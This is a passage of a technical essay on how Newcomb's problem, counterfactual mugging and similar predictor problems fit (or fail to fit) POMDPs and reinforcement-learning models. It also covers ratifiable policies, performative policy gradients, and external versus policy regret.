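Storing the prediction in a POMDP's hidden state does not solve the problem, because every POMDP induces an ordinary environment and the argument above applies to all ordinary environments. A theorem in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) makes it easier to see where the attempt fails. For any finite number of steps, one can move all of a POMDP's uncertainty into its initial state without changing anything an agent could observe.

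In this construction, the environment draws a list of how every random event would turn out before the first step: the starting state, the next state for each combination of state, action and time step, and the observation for each state and time step. The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The new hidden state consists of this list, the old state and the number of steps so far. After the initial draw, everything except the agent's choices is deterministic.

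Suppose someone has built a POMDP for counterfactual mugging with a fair coin and a probability q of a prize after tails. In Armstrong's version, the initial state has three possible types:

- heads, with probability ½;
- tails with a prize, with probability q/2;
- tails without a prize, with probability (1 − q)/2.

These probabilities are the same for every policy, because the initial state of a POMDP does not depend on the policy. Perfect prediction requires q = 1 for an agent that pays and q = 0 for one that refuses. The hidden state can contain a guess about the agent, but in a POMDP that guess cannot depend on the agent's policy before the agent has acted.

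Armstrong's theorem also applies to several agents that share the same list, so it lets us compare two agents that have the same luck. Suppose an agent that would pay and an agent that would refuse share a list that begins with tails. They take the same actions, so either both receive the prize or neither does. In counterfactual mugging, only the agent that would pay receives it.

Everitt and colleagues use a model in which the hidden state influences the action as well as the observation. For a single decision, the joint probability is P(s) · P(a | s) · P(o | s, a). The opaque box can then be full mostly when the agent one-boxes. But this model is not a POMDP, because in a POMDP the action depends on the hidden state only through the history. The model also does not determine whether the agent should evaluate an action using P(o | a), as in evidential decision theory, or the probabilities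 after an outside intervention sets the action, as in causal decision theory. Supra-POMDPs, an extension from infra-Bayesianism, keep the prediction in the hidden state but do not assign it a probability.

### When Newcomb's problem fits an ordinary environment

Ordinary models can represent some problems that involve a predictor, such as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. This problem has only two deterministic policies, and they take different actions, so the agent's action reveals its whole policy before the payoff arrives. An ordinary model can therefore treat the problem as a two-armed bandit that pays 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, since the payoffs 0 and 11 never occur. If the problem repeats, a deterministic bandit algorithm with sublinear regret learns to one-box in almost every round.

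The problem is still a bandit when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability α, the opaque box is full with probability α when the agent one-boxes and 1 − α when it two-boxes. The expected payoffs are 10α for one-boxing and 10(1 − α) + 1 = 11 − 10α for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better whenever α is above 0.55.

An ordinary environment no longer fits the problem when the agent can choose at random. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. In the version by Aryal and colleagues, a perfect predictor reads p and predicts one-boxing with the same probability, but does not foresee the agent's random draw. Two-boxing then pays 11 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If two agents both take both boxes, the one with p = 0.5 can expect 6 and the one with p = 0.9 can expect 10. Both have the same empty history and took the same action, so no ordinary environment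 can give both the right expected payoff.

The policy's value is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, because the opaque box contributes 10 with probability p and the agent takes the extra 1 with probability 1 − p. The best policy is to always one-box. But for any given p, two-boxing yields 1 more on average than one-boxing, since the prediction does not depend on the agent's random draw.

If the predictor could also foresee the draw, the action would again determine the payoff and the bandit model would fit. That change would not be enough for counterfactual mugging, where the model fails even for deterministic policies, because after tails the agent has not taken the action that the prediction is about.

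### Choosing a policy as the first action

One possible repair is to make the agent's choice of policy part of the history. Before the toss, the agent selects "pay" or "refuse", and it must follow that choice if the coin lands heads. The histories "pay, tails" and "refuse, tails" are then different, so an ordinary environment can give 10,000 dollars after the first and nothing after the second. This gives "pay" its correct expected value of 4,950 dollars and "refuse" its correct expected value of 0.

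The same method turns any Newcombian problem into a bandit whose arms are policies, but the number of arms grows quickly with the horizon. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of three, a policy assigns an action to each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sequences of observations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. With a horizon of ten, there are 2¹⁰²³.

However, this repair gives the agent a choice that it doesn't have in the original problem. Nesov's agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, when it is too late to commit. This difference in timing can change what causal decision theory recommends.

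Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay 300,000 dollars to sign a contract with a 2,000 dollar penalty for two-boxing. The transparent box contains 1,000 dollars. An agent that follows causal decision theory signs if the offer comes before the prediction. It then prefers one-boxing, so a reliable predictor fills the opaque box and the agent normally ends up with 700,000 dollars. If the offer comes after the prediction, the agent declines it, takes both boxes and normally gets only 1,000 dollars. An agent that follows evidential decision theory never signs, because it would one-box anyway.

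The commitment must also be binding. If the agent can select "pay" and still refuse after heads, the predictor responds to what the agent announces, not to what it would do. The best plan is then to announce "pay" and refuse, which has an expected value of $5,000.

### Predicting from past rounds

Another way to make the problem fit a Markov model is to replace the perfect predictor with one that extrapolates from the agent's past choices. Suppose the game repeats, and after tails the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars if it paid the last time the coin landed heads. The prize now depends on an action in the history, so the game is a small MDP whose state consists of the current side of the coin and the agent's most recent choice after heads.

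Paying is now an investment. On average, the coin lands tails once before the next heads, so a payment of 100 dollars brings in 10,000. If the agent discounts each later round by a factor γ, the expected return is

10,000 × (γ/2 + γ²/4 + γ³/8 + …) = 10,000 × γ/(2 − γ),

because the chance of k tails in a row is ½ᵏ. This exceeds 100 for any γ above about 0.02. Causal decision theory now favours paying too, since the payment brings about later prizes. Ordinary learning algorithms can also find this policy, because the agent sees the state and can change its record whenever the coin lands heads.

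With this repair, the predictor no longer responds to what the agent would do. This matters in the last of a known number of rounds, when paying can't earn a later prize. The best policy against the extrapolating predictor is to refuse to pay in that round, which saves 50 dollars on average. Against a predictor that reads the policy, the same refusal would cost 4,950 dollars on average, because the agent would also lose the prize after tails. In Nesov's problem, the only round is also the last one, and the predictor has no record to extrapolate from.

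### Simulating the agent

A predictor could also find out what the agent would do by running a copy of it. If the coin lands tails, the predictor tells the copy that the coin landed heads and asks for 100 dollars, and the copy can't tell that it isn't the real agent. The predictor gives the real agent 10,000 dollars if the copy agrees to pay.

One can treat the agent and its copy as a single decision-maker. When it hears "heads", it is either the real agent after heads or the copy after tails, each with probability ½. Paying loses 100 dollars in the first case and earns the real agent 10,000 in the second, so its expected value is 4,950. A POMDP can represent this decision with a hidden state that contains only the result of the toss, which is independent of the policy. The prediction comes from the copy's action.

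This model changes what the agent knows. In the original problem, an agent that hears "heads" knows that the coin landed heads. In this model, the agent could be a copy, in which case the coin landed tails. The model also assumes that the copy cares about the real agent's money, and it covers only predictors that run the agent. A predictor might instead work out the agent's answer by analysing its program, though perhaps no predictor could do this perfectly.

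After tails, the real agent does not remember the copy's answer. This is harmless in counterfactual mugging, because the real agent has nothing left to decide. But in Newcomb's problem, the copy chooses first and the real agent then faces the same choice, without knowing whether it is the copy. Forgetting earlier information is called imperfect recall. An agent that also can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision is called absentminded.

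Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver (1997) is the standard example. A driver passes two motorway exits that look the same, and can't remember whether this is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit has an expected payoff of

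4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The maximum is 4/3, at c = 2/3, so choosing at random is strictly better than either deterministic policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that this never happens in a POMDP where the agent remembers everything. The paper mentions simulated agents as one reason to study imperfect recall.

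The same calculation works for Newcomb's problem. If the copy and the real agent each one-box with probability p, the expected payoff is

10p² + 11p(1 − p) + 0 × (1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 9p.

This equals the value for a predictor that reads p, so imperfect recall can represent the random policies that no ordinary environment can.

The added flexibility makes planning harder. Tewolde and colleagues show that the value of a policy under imperfect recall is a polynomial in its action probabilities, and that every polynomial arises from some such game. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) relies on the same equivalence. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, even for games with at most three moves in which the agent cannot tell its decision points apart. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree,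 although that tree can be exponentially larger than a POMDP that describes the same problem.

*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) presents a new class of games that can be solved in polynomial time by changing the order of the actions. Its methods require that the agent is not absentminded, so they do not apply to Newcomb's problem with a copy.

Tewolde and colleagues also study weaker solutions because the best policy can be hard to find. In an equilibrium based on causal decision theory, the agent can't gain by changing its action at one decision while keeping its policy everywhere else, including at other decisions that look the same. Such an equilibrium can be worse than the best policy.

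For example, suppose the predictor asks for 101 dollars after heads, and after tails it gives the agent 100 dollars if two separate copies both agree to pay. If the agent pays with probability p, its expected gain is

½ × 100p² − ½ × 101p = 50p² − 50.5p.

Refusing gives 0 and always paying gives −0.5, so refusing is better. But always paying is also an equilibrium, because if a single copy refuses, the agent loses the whole prize, and at p = 0.99 the expected gain falls to −0.99. An agent that improves its policy in small steps can therefore get stuck at always paying.

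Even these weaker equilibria may be hard to compute. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding one to high precision is complete for CLS, a class of local search problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. In an equilibrium based on evidential decision theory, the agent considers changing its action simultaneously at all decisions that look the same. This rules out always paying in the example, but finding such an equilibrium is NP-hard in general. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis to games with several players.

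The regret bounds for POMDPs do not apply directly to these models. The algorithms behind those bounds learn from a complete record of the agent's actions and observations, but the real agent has no record of what its copy saw or did. Although the agent's policy determines how the copy acts, the agent has to infer the copy's action from the reward.

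## What value-based learning converges to when the environment responds to the policy

Value-based learning is a model-free method in which the agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated long-term reward. It can find the best policy in an ordinary MDP, but when the environment responds to the policy, an agent can estimate every action's value correctly and still settle on a bad policy.

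### Newcomblike decision processes

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this problem using what they call a Newcomblike decision process, an MDP whose transitions T(s, a, π) and rewards R(s, a, s′, π) may depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the state and action. The agent sees the state s and chooses action a with probability π(a | s). Unlike in a Newcombian problem, the process has no fixed horizon and the policy may be random.

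The motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen, careful driving may well look better. But if the car is always careful and other drivers know this, they cut it off more often and its journeys take longer.

Most of Bell and colleagues' results concern continuous processes, in which a small change in the policy changes the transition probabilities and expected rewards only slightly. They think many real cases are continuous. Even a predictor that can't read the agent's exact probabilities from its program can estimate them by running the program many times, and the predictor's response then varies smoothly with the policy.

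### Ratifiable policies

Let q(a | s, π) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. A value-based agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of this quantity. In Q-learning, the most common method, the agent updates its estimate after each step to

(1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the learning rate η determines how far the estimate moves.

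A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, it takes only actions with the highest value q(a | s, π), so that it is optimal in the environment it brings about. Weak ratifiability requires only that all the actions the policy takes in a state have the same value, so every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues assume in their main theorem that the agent becomes greedy and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Becoming greedy means that the agent eventually takes actions with nearly the highest estimated value with probability close to 1. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often.

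The proof is by elimination:

1. Suppose the policy converges to π, and that under π some action b is worth at least δ less than the best action.
2. The estimates converge to the true values under π, so each is eventually within δ/4 of its true value.
3. From then on, the estimate for b is at least δ/2 below the highest estimate.
4. A greedy agent therefore takes b with a probability that tends to zero, so π gives b probability zero.

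Q-learning satisfies the assumption about accuracy in continuous processes if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rates shrink suitably. If the agent stops exploring, its estimates may be wrong for actions it no longer takes, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the probability p of one-boxing, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It earns 1 per round, while always one-boxing earns 10, so an agent that converges to two-boxing has a regret of 9 per round. Always one-boxing is only weakly ratifiable. An agent can converge to it by giving up on two-boxing too early, for instance after trying it only while the predictor was leaving the box empty. In an ordinary bandit, continued exploration corrects such stale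 estimates, but here it would show the agent that two-boxing now pays 11 and give it a reason to leave the best policy.

Counterfactual mugging is worse for such a learner. After heads, paying costs 100 dollars and refusing costs nothing, whatever the policy. The prize after tails depends on π(pay | heads), but the agent never receives it after paying, so the value of paying does not include it. Refusing is the only strongly ratifiable choice after heads, and an agent that converges to refusing earns 4,950 dollars less per round on average than one that always pays.

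A strongly ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous process. Bell and colleagues prove this by applying Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map from each policy to the policies that are optimal in the environment it produces. But there can be several such policies, and some may be better than others. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a or b, and an opponent draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, and they earn 2, 1 and 2/3 per round. An agent that mostly chooses b sees that a does badly, because its opponent mostly chooses b too. It can therefore stay with b forever, earning 1 less per round than if it always chose a.

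### When the policy does not converge

The theorem restricts which policies a learner can converge to, but a learner's policy may never converge. Consider an ε-greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem, estimates each action's value by its average reward so far, and gradually lowers ε toward zero but never stops exploring.

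If the agent's early rewards favour two-boxing, it keeps two-boxing, because one-boxing then yields close to nothing whenever the agent tries it. If its early rewards favour one-boxing, the predictor nearly always fills the box, so one-boxing yields just under 10 on average and each exploratory two-boxing yields about 11. The average reward for two-boxing eventually overtakes that for one-boxing, and the agent switches. The predictor responds at once, so two-boxing yields about 1, and its average drops back below that of one-boxing within a round or two. The agent then returns to one-boxing.

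These switches continue forever, so the policy does not converge, but they become rarer as ε falls. Keeping the average for two-boxing near 10 takes nine exploratory rounds that pay 11 for every round that pays 1. The agent therefore one-boxes in almost every round, and its regret is sublinear. A regret of 9 per round results from convergence, which a value-based learner can avoid by luck.

In other problems, an agent that does not converge does badly. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1976, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If the agent stays with probability d, the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. The only ratifiable policy is d = 1/2, which is also the best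 policy, since the overall expected reward 20d(1 − d) reaches its maximum of 5 there.

An ε-greedy agent can't converge to this policy because it favours one city in every round. Even if it spends half its rounds in each city over the long run, as the best policy does, Death responds to its current policy, which makes its choice in each round nearly predictable. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2 per round instead of 5.

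Bell and colleagues prove some constraints on these frequencies for single-state processes and agents whose exploration dies out. If the frequencies converge and the agent keeps taking several actions in a positive share of rounds, always taking any one of those actions must be as good as always taking any other. When the agent mostly takes any one of them, some other action must be at least as good as that one. Both conditions hold in Death in Damascus, where an agent that always chooses the same city earns 0, whichever city it is, and would earn 10 by going to the other.

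### Experiments with softmax agents

A softmax agent can approach a random policy because it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Its choices are nearly uniform when the temperature τ is high and become greedy as τ falls to zero.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents in an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a and Damascus is worth 10a. The two are equal at a = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an expected reward of about 6.7. Always going to Aleppo earns 5. The asymmetry matters because a softmax agent at a high temperature mixes evenly even without learning. An even mix is the best policy in the original problem, so the agent would appear to have learned it.

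The temperature in round n was n^(−k), so a larger k meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as converged if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They ran 20,000 trials at each of a range of k values, and 510,000 at each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55. The agents converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate plotted against k had a distinct kink at k = 0.5.

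Sampling error is a plausible explanation for the kink. To go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, a softmax agent must value it τ ln 2 more than Damascus, which at k = 0.5 is only about 0.01 after 5,000 rounds. The random error in an average of n rewards shrinks like n^(−1/2). If the temperature falls faster than that, random errors can make the agent choose one city almost every time.

Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax agent almost surely never converges, even if it cools slowly. The problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. Near that policy, an action's expected reward rises steeply with its probability. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the three actions have expected rewards of about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The agent learns to favour whichever action it already takes most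 often, and so moves away from the only policy it could converge to.

Bell and colleagues' last example is a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents do not converge here even if the temperature falls slowly. They ran five softmax agents with a temperature of 1/ln t in round t and five ε-greedy agents with ε = 0.01. The runs support the conjecture but do not prove it. The ε-greedy agents moved between the three actions in cycles that lengthened over time.

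Convergence would be bad for the agent in this game, because the only ratifiable policy, uniform choice, is also the worst. The agent wins and loses equally often, so its expected reward is −9 times its probability of winning. That probability is highest under uniform choice, at 1/3, which gives −3 per round. Always playing rock earns 0, because the opponent also plays rock. The cycling ε-greedy agents lose only about 0.09 per round on average, because they are close to deterministic in each round. The same near-determinism makes ε-greedy agents do badly in Damascus.

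### Causal or evidential?

These results bear on a dispute over which decision theory reinforcement learning follows. Some call it causal because the agent chooses its actions freely, as if from outside the system, and learns what follows from them, while others call it evidential because the agent repeats actions that have coincided with high rewards. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this kind of learning leads to evidential decision theory.

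In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what the predictor observes:

| What the predictor observes | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Action with the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself, with 99 per cent accuracy | 9.9 | 1.1 | One-boxing |
| Only the probability p | 10p | 10p + 1 | Two-boxing |
| The probability and the agent's random draw | 10 | 1 | One-boxing |

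If the prediction tracks the action, the action is evidence about the content of the box. The learner's averages reflect this evidence, so it one-boxes, as evidential decision theory recommends. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the probability p is more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can act pseudo-randomly even if others know the probabilities from the source code.

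If the predictor reads only p, an agent with a fixed policy learns nothing about the box from its own random draw. The average reward after each action then equals the causal effect of taking it, and both decision theories recommend two-boxing to an agent that takes p as given. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) proves a related result for ordinary reinforcement learning. Conditional probabilities are causal if the learner can itself execute the policy that generated the data, but a hidden common cause may confound them if it can't.

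A learner whose policy changes can create such a common cause by pooling its records. Suppose it plays 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and another 100 with p = 0.1. One-boxing averages 9 over 90 rounds in the first period and 1 over 10 rounds in the second, or 8.2 overall. Two-boxing averages 10 over 10 rounds in the first period and 2 over 90 rounds in the second, or 2.8 overall. Two-boxing averaged 1 more in both periods, but one-boxing looks far better in the pooled record because the agent did it mostly when the box was full. This is also why the ε-greedy agent that averages over its whole past can keep returning to one-boxing.

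The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent whose overseer rewards each action according to the overseer's own estimate of its expected utility. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, an overseer that follows evidential decision theory and believes the predictor is 99 per cent accurate would give 9.9 for one-boxing and 1.1 for two-boxing, without checking what was in the box. An agent that maximises this reward would one-box even if its own reasoning were causal.

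### What an ordinary policy gradient leaves out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that increases its expected reward, rather than choosing the action with the highest estimated value. This might seem to solve the problem, since the agent is improving the policy itself.

The usual formula for the gradient, however, assumes that the environment does not respond to the policy. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is a product of factors π(a | s) from the policy and P(s′ | s, a) from the environment. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the derivative because they do not contain θ (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the key property of the policy gradient theorem, because it lets an agent estimate the gradient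 from experience without a model of the environment.

In Newcomb's problem, the terms that vanish change the sign of the gradient. A policy that one-boxes with probability p has value 1 + 9p, so the true slope is 9. The ordinary gradient holds the prediction fixed, which gives 10p − (10p + 1) = −1. The missing term is the effect of p on the prediction, which raises the payoff of both actions by 10 per unit of p and brings the total to 9. An agent that follows the ordinary gradient therefore moves towards two-boxing, just as a value-based agent does.

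The same calculation works for counterfactual mugging. If x is the probability of paying after heads, the ordinary gradient is ½ × (−100) = −50 and the missing term is ½ × 10,000 = 5,000, so the true slope is 4,950. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, both terms are 10 − 20d, so the ordinary gradient is half the true slope but has the correct sign and leads to the best policy.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the complete policy gradient formula for MDPs that respond to the policy, a setting they credit Bell and colleagues with proposing first. The formula has one extra term for how the transition probabilities change with the policy and another for how the rewards change. The agent therefore has to know or estimate how the environment responds, which the ordinary method doesn't require.

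An experiment in a small grid world compared the new algorithm with two older methods that search for performatively stable policies, meaning policies that are optimal in the environment they bring about. Over 20 runs of 1,000 iterations each, the new algorithm's average return rose from about 0 to about 18, or to 11 with an added reward for randomness. One of the older methods stayed near 0 and the other improved little. The older methods were designed to find a stable policy, so the result mainly confirms that a stable policy can be much worse than the best one.

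The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. In the most favourable case that Basu and colleagues analyse, the algorithm comes within order 1/(1 − γ) of the best policy's value, and more iterations do not remove this error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value of any policy lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the permitted error is of the same order as the whole range of values. Basu and colleagues find that the error disappears if the environment's response to the policy fades over time.

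### Scoring complete policies

An agent can avoid modelling the environment's response by trying out complete policies and comparing their rewards. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with probability p = 0.5 earns 5.5 per round on average, and one-boxing with p = 0.6 earns 6.4. The difference of 0.9 over a step of 0.1 gives the correct slope of 9, because the predictor has responded to both policies.

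In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) use comparisons of this kind to estimate the gradient. They prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the agent visits every state often enough. They also add a reward for randomness with weight λ, which must be large compared with the strength of the environment's response for the full guarantee to hold.

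That condition can change the problem considerably. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and Euclidean distances between policies, it requires λ to be at least about 5.1. At that value of λ, the policy that maximises the modified objective one-boxes with a probability of about 0.54 and earns 5.9 on the original scale, whereas always one-boxing earns 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Without any reward for randomness, the value rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, so following the correct gradient leads to always one-boxing.

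In other problems, even the correct gradient can lead to the wrong policy. In the game where the opponent draws from the agent's own policy, choosing a with probability p earns 2p² + (1 − p)². This payoff falls as p increases to 1/3 and then rises. An agent that starts below 1/3 and follows the gradient in small steps ends at always choosing b, which earns 1, although always choosing a earns 2. It would have to compare policies that are far apart to discover that always choosing a is better.

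Aryal and colleagues cite the convergence theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of relying on action values. Bell and colleagues mention a related method, in which the agent learns to predict expected reward from a description of the whole policy. In principle, this avoids the failures of action values, because the agent predicts 10 for always one-boxing and 1 for always two-boxing. They leave open how practical the method is.

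## What regret should be measured against

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the learner's probability p of one-boxing, a learner that converges to two-boxing has a regret of 9 per round compared with always one-boxing. But its regret is zero under the most common definition in online learning theory.

The two figures differ because one lets the predictor respond to the alternative policy and the other holds its prediction fixed.

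### External regret and policy regret

Suppose the agent follows policy πₜ in round t. Let Rₜ(π | σ₁…σₜ) be the expected reward for following π in round t when the environment responds to the policies σ₁ to σₜ. External regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy, usually one that always takes the same action, and holds the environment's responses fixed:

max over π of Σₜ [Rₜ(π | π₁…πₜ) − Rₜ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ)].

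Policy regret lets the environment respond to the alternative policy from the first round on:

max over π of Σₜ [Rₜ(π | π…π) − Rₜ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ)].

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. The other box always holds 1. The agent earns 1 + 9p per round on average. Two-boxing would earn 10p + 1 if the prediction stayed fixed, so the agent's external regret is p per round. Always one-boxing would earn 10 once the predictor responded to it, so the agent's policy regret is 9(1 − p) per round.

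| Policy | Reward per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| One-box with probability 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 0 | 9 |

No algorithm can keep both kinds of regret low in this problem. Total external regret is the sum of the agent's one-boxing probabilities, so it is sublinear only if their average tends to zero. An algorithm with sublinear external regret therefore two-boxes in almost every round, and its policy regret approaches 9 per round. The ε-greedy agent that keeps returning to one-boxing has sublinear policy regret, but its external regret is close to 1 per round.

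Counterfactual mugging shows the same conflict. An agent that always pays has an external regret of 50 dollars per round, because refusing would save 100 dollars after heads if the predictor still handed over the prize after tails. An agent that always refuses has no external regret, but its policy regret is 4,950 dollars per round.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that external regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the agent. External regret compares the agent's actions with alternatives, but assumes the environment would have reacted to those alternatives as it did to the agent's actual actions. An agent can even lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after a certain action, every action in the next round brings the maximum loss. An agent that repeats this action incurs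 the maximum loss in every later round, but its external regret stays constant because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

### When lower regret means lower reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent chooses the first option with probability p, that option gives a reward of ¼ + p/2 and the second gives p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is ¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 and its external regret is p²/4, so both increase with p. Always choosing the second option reduces regret to zero but gives the lowest expected reward, ¼, compared with ¾ for always choosing the first.

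In another of their examples, both options pay ¼ + p/2. Neither is ever better, so every policy has zero external regret, yet always choosing the first option earns three times as much as always choosing the second. A defender of two-boxing could reply to the earlier example that the second option really is better, whatever the prediction, but that reply does not work here.

In other problems, a deterministic agent can't avoid external regret. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, for example, option 0 pays ½. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 on this problem, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid ½ more.

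Suppose the offer repeats and the agent takes option 0 in a fraction x of the rounds. It earns x/2 per round on average. With the environment's responses held fixed, always taking option 0 would have earned ½ per round and always taking option 1 would have earned x. External regret per round is therefore max(½, x) − x/2. Its minimum is ¼, reached when the agent takes each option half the time and earns ¼ per round. Always taking option 0 doubles both the earnings and the external regret, to ½ per round.

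An agent can still achieve sublinear external regret if it can randomise independently of how the environment sets the rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise this way in practice, but they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on it.

They propose a criterion that never refers to the rewards of options the agent did not take. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

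1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations. In the rounds where the agent rejects it, the total of rewards minus promises over the tests so far must tend to minus infinity.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends option 0 and promises ½. Its promise is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least ½. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must also reach ½, which is possible only if it takes option 0 in almost every round.

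The same reasoning leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees each action, because one-boxing then pays 10 whenever the agent tries it. It does not lead to one-boxing if the predictor reads only the probability p, because an agent that usually two-boxes will mostly find the box empty when it tries one-boxing.

In counterfactual mugging, the criterion rules out always paying if the agent decides after seeing the coin. Consider a hypothesis that recommends refusing after heads, with a promised reward of 0, and promises 10,000 dollars after tails, where the agent has nothing to decide. An agent that always pays never tests the refusal, and it receives the promised prize after every tails, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. Its estimates must therefore eventually average at least 5,000 dollars per round, but it earns only 4,950, which violates the first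 condition. This happens because the criterion is myopic, meaning that it concerns only the reward for the current decision.

Computable agents can satisfy the criterion for any computable list of computable hypotheses. The agent gives each hypothesis a budget, caps its promised reward at that budget, and follows the hypothesis with the highest capped promise. It then subtracts that promise from the hypothesis's budget and adds the reward received. The agent also adds small allowances to the budgets regularly, so that it eventually retests hypotheses that have failed. The guarantees hold only in the limit, so they provide no regret rate.

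### Policy regret and the environment's memory

Policy regret is closer to what a learner should minimize, but no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every environment that reacts to past actions. Researchers in online learning call such an environment an adversary, even if it is not hostile. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses an adversary that remembers the first action forever.

This adversary creates the same kind of trap as environments A and B. If the agent starts with the action that its algorithm is most likely to choose first, it loses 1 in every later round; otherwise it loses nothing. The agent's policy regret therefore grows linearly, but its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss after the first round.

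An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm by simulating it. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, chooses arms at random and lowers the probability of arms that have brought high losses. The adversary can compute these probabilities itself and set each arm's loss equal to its probability. EXP3 then converges to choosing arms uniformly and, with k arms, loses about 1/k per round. Always pulling any single arm would have kept the total loss sublinear.

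Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent divides the rounds into batches of length τ > m. A bandit algorithm picks one action for each batch, the agent repeats that action throughout the batch, and the algorithm receives only the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, all the actions that affect the loss are the same, so the loss is what it would have been if the agent had taken that action from the beginning.

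If the bandit algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ because each batch has τ rounds. The second accounts for the m misleading rounds at the start of each batch, and the third for an incomplete batch at the end. If R(J) grows like √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this gives 10,000 batches of 100 rounds, so the first term is 10,000 and the second is 10,000m.

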